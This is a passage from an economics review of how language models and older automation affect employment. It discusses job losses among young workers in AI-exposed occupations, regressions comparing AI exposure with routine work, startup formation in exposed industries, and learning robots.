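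The number of accounting clerks could also have fallen because productivity rose faster than demand, as with the typists in Cavounidis and colleagues' example. Autor and Thompson rule this out in their model by assuming that demand responds strongly to price, but they acknowledge it as a plausible alternative.

A routine cognitive score alone cannot predict how automation affects pay. This may be why wages in routine occupations have not consistently fallen, even though employment has fallen. The same reasoning applies to AI. If a language model takes over the hardest part of a translator's job, more people can do what is left, and translators' pay may fall while their number grows. If it takes over a junior lawyer's searches and leaves the courtroom work, junior lawyers' pay could rise while their number falls.

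### Young workers since 2022

The clearest employment evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that remained in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It divided occupations into fifths by the GPT-4 task ratings and found no general loss of jobs. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4 per cent.

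Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. This left their employment in the more exposed occupations 19 per cent below the level it would have reached had it grown as fast as in the others. The shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap between more and less exposed occupations. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay hardly changed.

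The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to assist their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment declined among young workers in occupations that rely on codified, or written-down, knowledge and grew faster among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which comes from experience.

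This resembles the old boundary between routine and non-routine tasks, but codified knowledge covers much more than routine work. Programming textbooks codify much of what a junior programmer knows, yet they contain no set of steps for writing a new program. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present case studies of both software development, which is non-routine cognitive work, and customer service, which includes many scripted exchanges. SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford University, reports that employment of older workers in customer service held steady or kept growing.

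Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they control for the education that occupations require, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. More and less exposed occupations also had somewhat different trends before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. Two findings support AI as an explanation. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

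Other studies disagree about the cause. Gan cites Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, who studied firms that advertised for staff to integrate generative AI. Within six quarters, junior employment at these firms fell by about 9 per cent relative to other firms, also through slower hiring. Gan also cites Lambert and Schindler, who found that the effect of AI exposure on hiring shrank sharply, and often disappeared, once they included a measure of how easily people can do a job from home. This conflicts with Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a gap that remained after they controlled for remote work. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites further conflicting evidence, including a study by Chandar that found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in a national household survey.

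The age pattern could reflect either a new mechanism or a continuation of the old one. Older software would probably affect experienced clerks too, which suggests a new mechanism. But weak hiring also accounted for part of the decline in routine cognitive employment after the Great Recession, and when firms stop hiring, their youngest group of workers shrinks first.

### AI exposure and routine work in the same regression

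The natural test would regress employment growth on AI exposure, routine cognitive work and routine manual work together, but such regressions are rare. The closest precedent is Coelli and Borland's study of the years 2013 to 2018. It found that Frey and Osborne's automation probability lost most of its predictive power once the regression included separate classes of routine work. However, that probability measured computerisation in general rather than what language models can do.

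Gan comes closer for the current period by regressing white-collar employment growth on AI exposure, RTI and the share of "execution" in each occupation. Execution means producing something, such as a draft or a calculation, while evaluation means judging whether it is right. This distinction differs from routineness, since a mathematician's work is non-routine execution and a proofreader's is routine evaluation. The next table shows how much more slowly employment grew each year in an occupation with 20 percentage points more AI exposure, holding execution and RTI fixed. Standard errors are in brackets.

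| Period | Slower annual growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2012–16 | 0.9 (0.3) |
| 2016–19 | 1.1 (0.4) |
| 2019–22 | 0.7 (0.4) |
| 2022–25 | 1.8 (0.3) |

The occupations that language models can now help with were already growing slowly a decade before ChatGPT. Something other than generative AI, quite possibly older software, must explain that earlier slow growth. The relationship between exposure and slow growth became stronger after 2022, and Gan rejects the hypothesis that it was the same in the last three periods. But the period in which it was weakest includes the pandemic. Compared with 2016 to 2019, the increase is 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 0.5 if the errors in the two estimates are uncorrelated, so it could be due to chance.

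Because these regressions control for routine work only through the merged index, their AI estimates could include job losses that older software caused in clerical jobs, where AI exposure tends to be higher. Researchers could measure how much of the AI estimate is the older routine cognitive effect by using separate scores for routine cognitive and routine manual work. They would also need a score for non-routine analytic work to test whether AI was reducing employment in the work that the 2003 classification treated as safe.

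### New businesses in exposed industries

Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, find that after generative AI was released, the number of new firms in industries with above-median exposure to it rose by over 20 per cent relative to less exposed industries. They counted new single-site firms from 2020 to 2024 in a commercial directory of American businesses. In the Census Bureau's monthly data, which cover only about 20 broad sectors, the relative increase in business applications was only 3.8 per cent. New firms in exposed industries had about 25 per cent fewer employees each, but there were enough of them to raise total employment in new firms by 7 per cent.

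Bena and colleagues measure an industry's exposure to AI by averaging its occupations' scores on Anthropic's index of observed use, weighted by employment. They do not compare this measure with the share of routine cognitive work. A routine share is calculated in a similar way, but different industries rank highest. Software and other information technology industries score highest on observed use, car making and healthcare are in the middle, and delivery and mining are near the bottom. On the routine measure that Altindag and colleagues used, insurance and banking were far above average because of their clerical work.

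An ability-based score ranks finance much higher. *Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher, 2026) used Felten's scores for 19 sectors and found that business applications grew by about 15 percentage points more for each additional point of exposure. The table compares six of these sectors' actual growth between October 2022 and March 2026 with the growth this relationship predicts.

| Sector | AI exposure | Actual growth | Predicted growth |
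|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 2.04 | 7% | 44% |
| Professional and technical services | 1.71 | 46% | 39% |
| Information | 1.11 | 38% | 30% |
| Retail | −0.05 | 10% | 12% |
| Manufacturing | −0.41 | −7% | 7% |
| Administrative and support services | −0.58 | 15% | 4% |

Finance has high AI exposure and a lot of routine cognitive work, but growth in applications there fell far short of the prediction. Applications grew fastest in sectors where the exposed work is mostly professional. Regulation and the cost of capital may keep new firms out of finance, and one sector is weak evidence, but these results do not suggest that routine office work is driving the recent growth.

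Bena and colleagues' evidence on what the new firms do fits this reading. Among startups founded since 2023 whose websites gave enough information, 43 per cent sold a product or service that depended on generative AI. Their founders had mostly left growing companies and took no apparent pay cut, so they do not appear to be displaced clerks who became self-employed. But the sample consists mainly of technology companies and would miss a bookkeeper who registers a one-person business. The evidence also reveals a weakness in the main comparison. The industries that use AI most are often the ones that build it, so a rush to sell AI products would raise entry there even if AI had not made it cheaper to run a firm.

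### Robots that learn

Exposure scores for language models do not measure exposure to robots and other moving machines. Eloundou and colleagues concluded in 2023 that manual work was not exposed to language models for the time being, even with additional software. Manual work could still be exposed to robots that use AI to interpret camera images and choose their movements.

A conventional industrial robot repeats a programmed path, so it suits routine manual work in a factory where parts are in fixed positions. A robot that learns from examples could handle objects that vary in shape or position. That ability would matter more to cleaners and other non-routine manual workers than to press operators, whose work older machines can often do. Driverless taxis already do the work of drivers, a large non-routine manual occupation.

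How quickly other jobs follow depends on the technology's cost and reliability as well as on what it can do. Many offices can use the same language model over the internet, but each robot has to be built, installed and maintained. Kogan and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that robots accounted for less than 0.3 per cent of spending on equipment and were concentrated in a few industries.

If learning robots spread, a score that measures only repetitive factory work would be poor at identifying the jobs exposed to them. The O*NET routine manual composite might identify those jobs better because it also covers much other physical work.
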